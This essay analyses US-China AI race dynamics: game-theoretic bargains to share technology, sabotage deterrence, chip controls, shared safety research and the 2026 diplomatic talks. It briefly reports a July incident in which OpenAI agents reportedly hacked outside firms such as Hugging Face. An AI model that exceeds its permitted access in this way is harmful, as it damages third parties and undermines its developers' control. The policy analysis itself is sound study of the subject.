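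In their model, two states decide in each period whether to pay for AI research. Research may produce a useful discovery, and it may cause an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race. The state that develops it first receives a benefit in every later period, and the other suffers a loss.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both race from then on. The leader gets a guaranteed win, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, since only the leader tries out new designs and the laggard receives those that already work.

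Whether the leader and the laggard accept a bargain depends on the gap between them. If the everyday benefits of AI are small, a laggard far enough behind gives up with or without a bargain. If those benefits are moderate and the stakes of winning are high, both sides accept only when the gap is neither too large nor too small, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In one of their numerical examples, a laggard one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. When the laggard is two discoveries behind, both sides accept. When it is three or more behind, the leader refuses, because it expects to win anyway. If the everyday benefits are very large, the two sides don't reach a bargain at any gap.

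Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to reach. In the same example, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 in every later period. If that loss were only 1, the laggard would accept the bargain whatever the gap between them, but the leader would no longer fear a race enough to offer it.

Regular payments to stay out of the race can fail because a laggard that receives money instead of technology falls further behind, which gives the leader less and less reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee that the payments will end once it is too far behind to race, so it will want to start racing before then. The leader can foresee this too, so the deal may never begin. A single large payment has a different problem, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that stops sharing. However, Stafford and Trager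 find some conditions under which regular payments work and technology sharing doesn't.

The bargain can hold even if the leader cannot detect secret research. When transformative AI is probably far off, or accidents are likely and damaging, the laggard gains little by paying for research whose results it will soon receive for free. When transformative AI may be close, the laggard can benefit from secret research, so the leader won't share in the first place.

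Stafford and Trager's main historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Other countries, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 capable of building a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between states with the technology and states without it. The superpowers then added a duty to share peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

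The treaty is encouraging evidence, but sharing may not be the main reason for its success. Some studies find that civilian nuclear assistance makes a state more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme. Many members could rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. China would have no such protector if it let the United States reach superintelligence first.

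The main political difficulty with applying the bargain to AI is finding terms that both Washington and Beijing would accept. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Plan A attracts China with access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Stafford and Trager's version keeps the gap constant by asking the laggard to stop its own research and accept that it will lose.

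The United States may also have less to offer than the model assumes. In Gan's scenario, the follower at first gets most of its progress through diffusion, without promising anything in return. American developers would have to protect their discoveries better before their government could trade those discoveries for restraint. Sharing them makes the American promise more believable, but sharing too much would let China break out faster and leave less time to respond, which can make China's promise harder to rely on.

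Rivals could agree to share the winner's gains instead of the technology, an arrangement known as a windfall clause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that if the winner had to give up a large enough part of its gains, neither player would deploy dangerous AI early just to be first. In Gan's example, the share would have to be about 22 per cent. A breakout would then be worth no more than cooperation, and a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. A court could enforce a windfall clause against a company, but not against a state that had just gained control over everyone else, so states would need to share access along the way, before anyone won.

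### Sanctions and sabotage

Threats reduce what a state can expect to gain from a breakout. Sanctions and chip controls are the mildest, and they work best against a country that depends on foreign suppliers. China is trying to build every part of the chip supply chain itself, and it can retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths. A country that loses access to new chips can also keep using those it has installed, so sanctions imposed after a breakout might achieve little within a response window of a few months.

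Sabotage could work faster. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A rival might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and bomb data centres only as a last resort. These threats are meant to make the leading state expect racing to fail.

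MAIM works by prevention, whereas mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff its name recalls, relies on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These cases show that states do sabotage dangerous projects. But Germany was already at war with the saboteurs, and neither Iran nor North Korea could hit back as hard as China or the United States could.

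Critics doubt that a state would know when to act. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear attack is a clear red line, whereas AI development has no equally obvious one. Deterrence by sabotage also assumes that states can detect and interrupt AI progress before it leads to systems smarter than people, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). David Abecassis, a researcher at MIRI, warns that AI systems might reach that point within days or weeks of fully automating AI research.

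Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have an intelligence explosion taking months or years, and that states could choose an earlier red line if it proved shorter. They also deny that a red line must be exact. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is a fair reply to the demand for precision, but a blackout is sudden and everyone notices it. A developer can enlarge its data centres and training runs gradually, so that no single step seems worth a war. The reply would also be weaker after years of growth in compute, when an intelligence explosion might take only weeks.

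A second objection is that sabotage doesn't punish anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues, who point out that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts voluntarily or its rival wrecks it. It may therefore decide to risk continuing. If sabotage in Gan's example returned both states to mutual restraint, and the cheater lost only the extra 0.6 it had spent on racing, sabotage would have to succeed at least 54 per cent of the time to deter a breakout. If discovery instead led to a full race, a 32 per cent chance of discovery would be enough.

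Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that races anyway. The racer has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it may avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignores warnings and refuses to negotiate, it also reveals its intentions. This could slow a breakout, though a treaty partner would presumably want more than a delay.

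The most serious worry is that an attack on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Khoja think critics are blaming MAIM for a danger that comes from the race itself. They argue that states that feared domination would be tempted to attack anyway, and that agreed warnings, inspections and smaller first steps would make them less likely to do so in a panic. This is persuasive if the temptation already exists. But if most officials don't yet see superintelligence as a threat to their country's survival, a policy of threatening sabotage could help convince them that it is.

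Deterrence also requires both sides to remain easy to attack. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers learned to resist hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only remaining means of attack, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, concludes that a government that preferred MAIM to a race should build data centres in remote places and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity. But weaker cybersecurity would also help anyone who wanted to steal a model, including criminals and terrorists.

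RAND analysts Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient so that attacks are less useful. Mazarr, also at RAND, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Resilience lowers the risk that a crisis turns into an attack, but it also protects a developer that is breaking an agreement, so it must be combined with good verification.

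Delaney roughly estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's judgements, but they suggest that sabotage is too uncertain to sustain an agreement alone. It may still push states towards one, because a government that expects an attack if its rival becomes suspicious has good reason to let inspectors confirm that it is complying.

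### Countries outside the agreement

Economic pressure is more promising against third countries, which mostly lack the chips to build superintelligence. These countries still matter because a pause by the United States and China would give them a chance to catch up and let companies move forbidden work abroad.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an agreement designed to make staying outside difficult and expensive. Members would move their advanced chips into monitored clusters and refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to non-members. MIRI thinks this could work because the supply chain depends on a few companies. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest details. A country without access to these firms would be left with chips that gradually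 wear out or become obsolete.

Countries that joined would get access to the members' computing clusters for approved uses, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Members would ban imports of AI services from non-members. If a country moved towards superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally by seizing or destroying its hardware.

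The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how terms like these can attract members. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. *Montreal versus Kyoto* (Scott Barrett, 1999) compares it with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Any country could benefit from a healthier ozone layer without giving up CFCs, so each had a reason to leave the effort to others. The Montreal Protocol removed much of the advantage of staying out by banning trade between members and non-members in CFCs and products that contained them. Outsiders lost more customers as more countries joined. The treaty took effect only once at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no country had to bear the cost almost alone. From 1990, rich members also paid poorer members' extra costs of complying.

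The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable trade penalty. A country that missed its target was supposed to make larger cuts later, but it could avoid them by leaving. The United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011. Barrett also explains why a trade penalty would have been harder to use for greenhouse gases than for CFCs. A ban on CFCs affected a few identifiable products, but making almost any product releases greenhouse gases. A broad trade ban would therefore hurt the countries imposing it, and outsiders might not believe the threat.

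AI chips are more like CFCs in this respect, since few companies make them and customs officers can identify them. But the Montreal Protocol addressed an easier problem. The American government estimated that the treaty would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion at a cost of $21bn, and that cutting CFCs would be well worth the money even if no other country did so. For the United States this was close to Harmony. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas a government can't buy a substitute for leading in AI. Barrett's terms could therefore help the United States and China to bring in other countries, but they don't explain how the two would reach an agreement with each other.

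MIRI acknowledges that chip controls would weaken over time if outsiders found ways to train powerful models with fewer chips, though it expects that a country with little compute would need many years to do this. Researchers could also move abroad, and even a few might make a large difference to a small programme.

The draft treats departing members almost as strictly as outsiders. A country that leaves has 12 months to help neutralise its chip clusters, and members can still act against it afterwards if it races. These terms would stop a small country from joining, collecting the benefits and leaving with the chips. They would be much harder to impose on the United States or China, and they conflict with reciprocity, because a superpower that had to give up its clusters on leaving could no longer threaten to race.

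### Safety research that rivals can share

Some inducements can work without a penalty for refusal. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries were safer if Soviet weapons had better locks, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how American bombs worked.

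Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look for similar opportunities in AI. They ask whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help one rival catch up, expose other secrets or give someone a chance to plant a flaw.

| Area | What rivals might do together | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
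| Verification | Develop ways to check how much compute a training run used | Engineers reveal chip designs or hide a backdoor in the tool |
| Protocols | Agree on what counts as an AI incident | Governments promote standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Run a shared computing cluster for safety experiments | Somebody uses it for capability research or tampers with it |
| Evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities | Testers pass on methods that make models more capable |

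Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Verification tools can confirm a claim about a system without improving it, and developers could publish the tools' designs and pay outsiders to find hidden flaws. Evaluations are riskier because a good tester tries to get the best performance out of a model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the idea into some of their products. Some tests avoid this problem. Rivals could compare how often their models produce false or biased answers without discussing cyberattacks or weapons.

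The ranking comes from reasoning about each area, not from measuring how much past projects leaked, and it doesn't compare the areas' benefits. It does fit what rivals would need for an agreement, since verification tools are of little use unless both sides trust them.

Shared safety research could either reduce or increase the temptation to cheat. Matched safety work during a pause makes Gan's agreement last longer, because it makes restraint more valuable. But a safety method can also make a breakout less dangerous. If shared research halved every probability of catastrophe in Gan's example, cooperation would be worth 2.65 and a breakout 3.7, so the gap would grow from 0.7 to 1.05. Both states would still be better off, even in a race, which would be worth 1.6 to each instead of 1.0. Sharing safety methods is therefore worth doing, but other terms would have to address the greater temptation.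 Threatening to stop sharing would be a poor penalty, because a state that withheld a safety method would increase the danger to itself.

### From treaty to data centre

A government that signs a treaty still has to control the companies that own the chips. Those companies may lose a great deal of business under its limits, and signing it won't change their interests. MIRI expects firms that pay for compliance to lobby against joining if competitors abroad can undercut them. Firms could also move staff to another country or keep working in secret.

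Criminal law can make it less useful to move banned research to a non-member country. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each member to outlaw the activities it bans, both on its territory and by its citizens abroad. MIRI's draft would similarly have members forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach, equip or otherwise assist banned AI research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved to a non-member would still risk arrest on returning home. Members would also pay former AI developers to work on safer projects, so a foreign programme would have to offer more to hire them.

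A licence to operate data centres gives the company itself something to lose if it breaks the agreement. Suppose a secret training run would be worth $5bn to a developer, and losing its licence would cost it $100bn. The developer does better to comply if the chance of being caught is more than 5 per cent. A $1bn fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. But the threat of losing a licence is less of a deterrent when a country's economy and armed forces depend on the company, because the government may hesitate to close it and the company will know this.

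Plan A would make such favouritism harder to hide. According to Astral Codex Ten, each country would move its chips to licensed data centres that the other's auditors could inspect. Auditors in the chip factories would check that new chips went there too. A government could still protect a favourite company, but the rival government would learn if the company moved chips or did forbidden work.

Liability can influence decisions that a licence doesn't cover, such as how much testing to do before an approved release. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats it as a complement to sharing the prize. Liability makes unsafe deployment more expensive, and sharing reduces the reward for being first. Since a company can lose only what it owns, liability for a catastrophe won't be enough. A law implementing a treaty could instead penalise a breach before any harm occurred and make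 executives pay from their own money. A manager who stood to earn a bonus from an early launch would then have a personal reason to obey the treaty.

None of these penalties deters a company that expects to keep its work secret, but its employees could report it. Suppose 200 people know about a forbidden project, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 87 per cent. If fear of dismissal or prosecution cuts each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the figure falls to 18 per cent. Real employees don't decide independently, and a cheating company would choose people it trusted. Even so, legal protection for those who report violations could make a cheating company more likely to be exposed, at little cost.

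The hardest case is a project that the government is hiding. The government won't revoke its own licence or sue its own laboratory, and it might bring espionage charges against an engineer who spoke to foreign inspectors. MIRI's draft therefore offers asylum to people who expose violations, places auditors inside selected organisations and lets inspectors interview researchers. When members have a credible concern, inspectors can demand access within 24 hours. An engineer at a secret state laboratory would still be taking an enormous risk by speaking out, and would have to trust another country to protect their family too.

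## What the United States and China have agreed so far

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and set up a channel to warn each other about incidents. According to the American side, the two countries' leaders had also agreed that AI needs minimum guardrails and that people should take part in major military decisions. Neither government has announced a limit on the speed of AI development, a system of inspections or a penalty for breaking these promises.

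### Early statements

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the United States and China joined 26 other countries and the European Union in warning that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to study the risks together but accepted no limits. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 without announcing a joint commitment. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

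The nuclear understanding required little change from either government. Neither wanted software to start a nuclear war, so both would probably have kept people in charge anyway. Neither could check whether the other was keeping its promise, because an outsider can't tell whether a commander is weighing a decision or approving whatever a computer recommends. But each now knew that the other recognised the danger.

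### From Beijing to Washington

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). According to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), they signed nothing on guardrails, and four months later the chips that Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not reaching buyers there.

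Fudan University (2026) nevertheless called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that strategic competition had not changed and that future talks would manage tensions without resolving them. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

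Some former American officials supported the talks for a more self-interested reason. They thought Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That prospect gives Chinese officials an equally good reason to say little. Talks can raise the same conflict between openness and security as inspections do, though much less is at stake because delegations choose what they say.

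China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). It was the first AI session under the trade mechanism, but the two countries had already met in Geneva. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

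In public, Trump rejected any such rules. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he told the United Nations on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi then said that AI development must always be under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that China was more open to setting boundaries. However, Xi named no boundary, and a government can call for human control while training stronger models as fast as it can.

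AI companies asked for more than either president did. On 23 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council that governments begin with rules every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and then a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting and said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

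The Washington summit produced only part of this. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with its next session planned for November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthrough. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought contact between working-level officials could make the relationship more durable than friendship between two leaders could.

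The two governments use different names for what they are discussing. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese list, however, calls it AI. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems far beyond human ability. An American official who announces an agreement on super intelligence may therefore mean one about chatbots or drones.

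### Who would call, and about what?

Some observers compare the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, public statements still didn't explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

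The OpenAI incident in July shows why the threshold matters. If the company's agents had hacked a Chinese bank instead of firms such as the AI company Hugging Face, Beijing would have wanted to know at once that the hack was an accident and not an American attack. If OpenAI had stopped the agents inside its own network, Washington might have seen no reason to tell anyone, although Chinese developers could have learned from the failure. In either case, OpenAI would have known before the US government did, so the channel also depends on how quickly developers report to their own governments.

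A state has some incentive to use the channel honestly. Suppose, for illustration, that admitting an accident would cost it $5bn in embarrassment and exposed secrets, while retaliation from a rival that mistook the accident for an attack would cost it $50bn. The state would then do better to give a warning whenever the chance of such a mistake, if it stayed silent, is above 10 per cent. The channel is therefore likely to carry warnings about accidents that the rival would notice anyway. A state has less reason to report accidents that stay hidden inside a laboratory, though these may reveal the most about a coming loss of control.

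The original hotline was useful for this kind of explanation. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Washington used it to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards a damaged American ship. A country could use an AI channel in the same way to explain a sudden burst of activity that the other had noticed in its data centres. During a pause, the explanation might stop a false alarm from ending the agreement, though a government that was cheating would also offer an innocent explanation.

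### November's talks and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described the American plan for the dialogue in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Exchanging practices is a weaker step than adopting common ones, because each country could keep testing as it does now, or continue not to test at all.

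It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. EconoTimes described the session as still due on the 17th, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The leaders discussed AI there, and Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue. But the American and Chinese accounts of the meeting don't describe a separate session of officials or any result from one.

The best-known result of the Shenzhen meeting, the two leaders' reported support for "minimum guardrails" on AI, is one of the least certain. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so the exact wording may not be Trump's. According to Reuters, he made a similar statement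 to Fox News the same day, saying that both leaders backed safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) also reports the Fox News interview and adds that the Chinese account sets out no specific new rules.

*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the Chinese account from Xinhua. In that account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, while Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Both governments therefore say they discussed safety, but only the American side has spoken of agreed guardrails.

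The statement on military AI has a firmer source. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). In the same interview, he described a narrower promise that AI shouldn't act on its own in "major military actions". The narrower promise might allow a drone that picks its own target, which the broader one would prohibit.

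Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. It could require an officer to examine each target, or only to press a button each morning to approve every target a model has selected.

Even so, the pledge goes further than the one from 2024, because it covers conventional war as well as nuclear weapons. A promise about major operations should be easy to keep, because leaders have their own reasons to keep machines from starting a war. It would be much harder to keep a promise about every shot. In a conventional war, an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, so each army would be tempted to automate first.

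### What the promises cost

The next table lists what the two governments would be expected to do under each commitment. None has an announced penalty, so the last column gives the likely consequence of a breach.

| Commitment | Cost of keeping it | What the rival can check | Likely consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Officials' time, and some risk of revealing too much | Whether the meetings take place | The talks lapse |
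| Incident channel | Embarrassment, and clues about weaknesses | Whether somebody answers, but not whether every incident is reported | The rival stops believing later warnings |
| Exchange of testing practices (expected) | Little, unless the methods also improve capability | What it receives, but not whether the other side uses it | The rival stops sharing |
| Humans in major military decisions (American account) | Some speed in war | Almost nothing | The rival automates its own decisions, if it finds out |
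| Minimum guardrails (American account) | Unknown until somebody defines them | Nothing yet | Unknown |

The commitments in the table require so little that a state has little to gain by breaking them. In this respect they are self-enforcing, and they can survive without inspectors or penalties. But they are also easy to keep while racing, because neither country has to give up a training run, a chip or a month of development to comply.

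Bessent seemed to regard this as an advantage. He said that competition wouldn't affect the military pledge, and that American laboratories still had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This suggests that Washington accepted the pledge partly because it doesn't restrict competition in AI.

### Export controls on both sides

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the best chip China could buy with a licence. He added that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while China tried to develop its own.

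Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi Jinping's main requests at the Washington summit. The United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. When a journalist asked about it on 16 November, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman objected to closed and exclusive circles in AI, as 曾 (2026) reported for China News Service in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

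In October, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites and apps. It exempts technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Chinese open-weight models could therefore keep spreading, but any later US-China agreement to share advanced methods would have to clear export controls in both countries.

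Chip controls can be compatible with a safety agreement. If they keep China's compute low, a Chinese breakout would take longer, which would make it safer for the United States to slow down. But they also reduce what China can expect from cooperation, which in Gan's example shortens the time a pause can last. Looser controls would be valuable to Beijing, so Washington could offer them in return for Chinese restraint. Instead, Washington tightened them in November, and no report of the meeting mentions a link between chips and safety.

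The meeting went ahead anyway, and the mood was friendly. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a brief hug and a rare welcome at the airport from Xi himself. Cooperation on AI safety may be strong enough to survive a dispute over chips, or neither side may have invested enough in it yet for a threat to withdraw to be useful.

Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, a government that walked out of it would put tariff cuts and farm sales at risk, which is a reason to stay. But a dispute over tariffs could also disrupt the dialogue. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and AsiaOne expects its fate to depend on the leaders' next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapsed and the incident channel closed as a result, the two countries would lose their means of explaining an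 accident just as they became more likely to suspect an attack.

### Global rules and autonomous weapons

Trump treats an arrangement with China as separate from global rules. On the day he spoke of reasonable rules with Xi, he told an Asia-Pacific economic meeting that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, according to News Made Clear. These positions are compatible if he wants to reach an agreement with China, the one country he regards as a serious competitor, without involving other governments.

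China says it prefers a wider forum. After the Washington summit, its foreign ministry welcomed further talks with the United States but called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In July it had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. A coalition that withheld chips from non-members, as MIRI proposes, would face this objection.

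On 21 November, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to write the text, and that governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

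This decision came two days after Trump and Xi met, and it concerns much the same question of when a machine may use force. Their pledge was quicker to make because only the two of them had to agree, and they needed no written text. The Geneva process is slower, but it should produce definitions. Without those, nobody can say whether an army that lets software choose targets from an approved list has broken its commitment. Making an agreement legally binding would help less than it seems, because the software inside a weapon would be just as hard to inspect.

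### Public concern

Americans are more worried about the pace of AI than their government's policy suggests. In a poll published in October, 64 per cent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

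These answers show that a president who slowed AI down could find public support. But neither question mentions China, so the answers don't show whether voters would accept a slowdown if they thought China might cheat. People can also be concerned about AI and still vote on prices or immigration. Trump did say in November, after his party's midterm losses, that he wouldn't veto reasonable safeguards at home, though he objected to any that would destroy trillions of dollars in value.

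Beijing may feel less of this pressure. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. China's leaders also don't face competitive elections. If public worry pushes the two countries towards an agreement, the pressure will probably come mostly from the United States, even though its president has spoken more strongly against rules than China's has.

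### First steps or cheap promises?

The case for optimism is that the talks have moved quickly. The two governments agreed to talk in May, held a session and promised an incident channel in September, and reportedly made a pledge on military AI in November. Officials who meet regularly can agree on what terms mean before a crisis forces them to. They could also use the dialogue to plan a joint trial of verification equipment, modelled on the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988.

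Sceptics can reply that none of these steps shows whether a government wants restraint or intends to race. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the United States would hold back if China did. Suppose also that a government that wanted restraint would accept an incident channel 95 per cent of the time, and that one that intended to race would accept it 90 per cent of the time, because it would give up almost nothing by doing so. If the United States accepts, China should raise its estimate only to 51 per cent. In the trust game calculated earlier, a state needs to be more than 67 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before restraint is the better choice.

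Now suppose that the United States opened a large commercial data centre to Chinese monitoring equipment. If a government that wanted restraint had a 60 per cent chance of doing this, and one that intended to race had a 10 per cent chance, China's estimate of the probability that the United States wanted restraint would rise to 86 per cent. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why one major concession can be stronger evidence of restraint than a long series of minor ones.

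The Cold War hotline fits both readings. The United States and the Soviet Union set it up in 1963 but didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, after the Soviet nuclear arsenal had grown severalfold. The hotline made an accidental war less likely, but it didn't slow the arms race, and it would be hard to show that it hastened the missile limits.

The evidence so far suggests that the sceptics are right about the race. Both countries tightened their controls on technology in the same weeks that they discussed safety, and neither has made a sacrifice that a government intent on winning would refuse. The promises still have value, because a warning that prevented one mistaken retaliation would justify the whole effort. The channel could also provide better evidence of intentions once one government uses it. If that government reported an embarrassing accident that its rival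 would never have discovered, it would be accepting real harm to itself for the other's safety.
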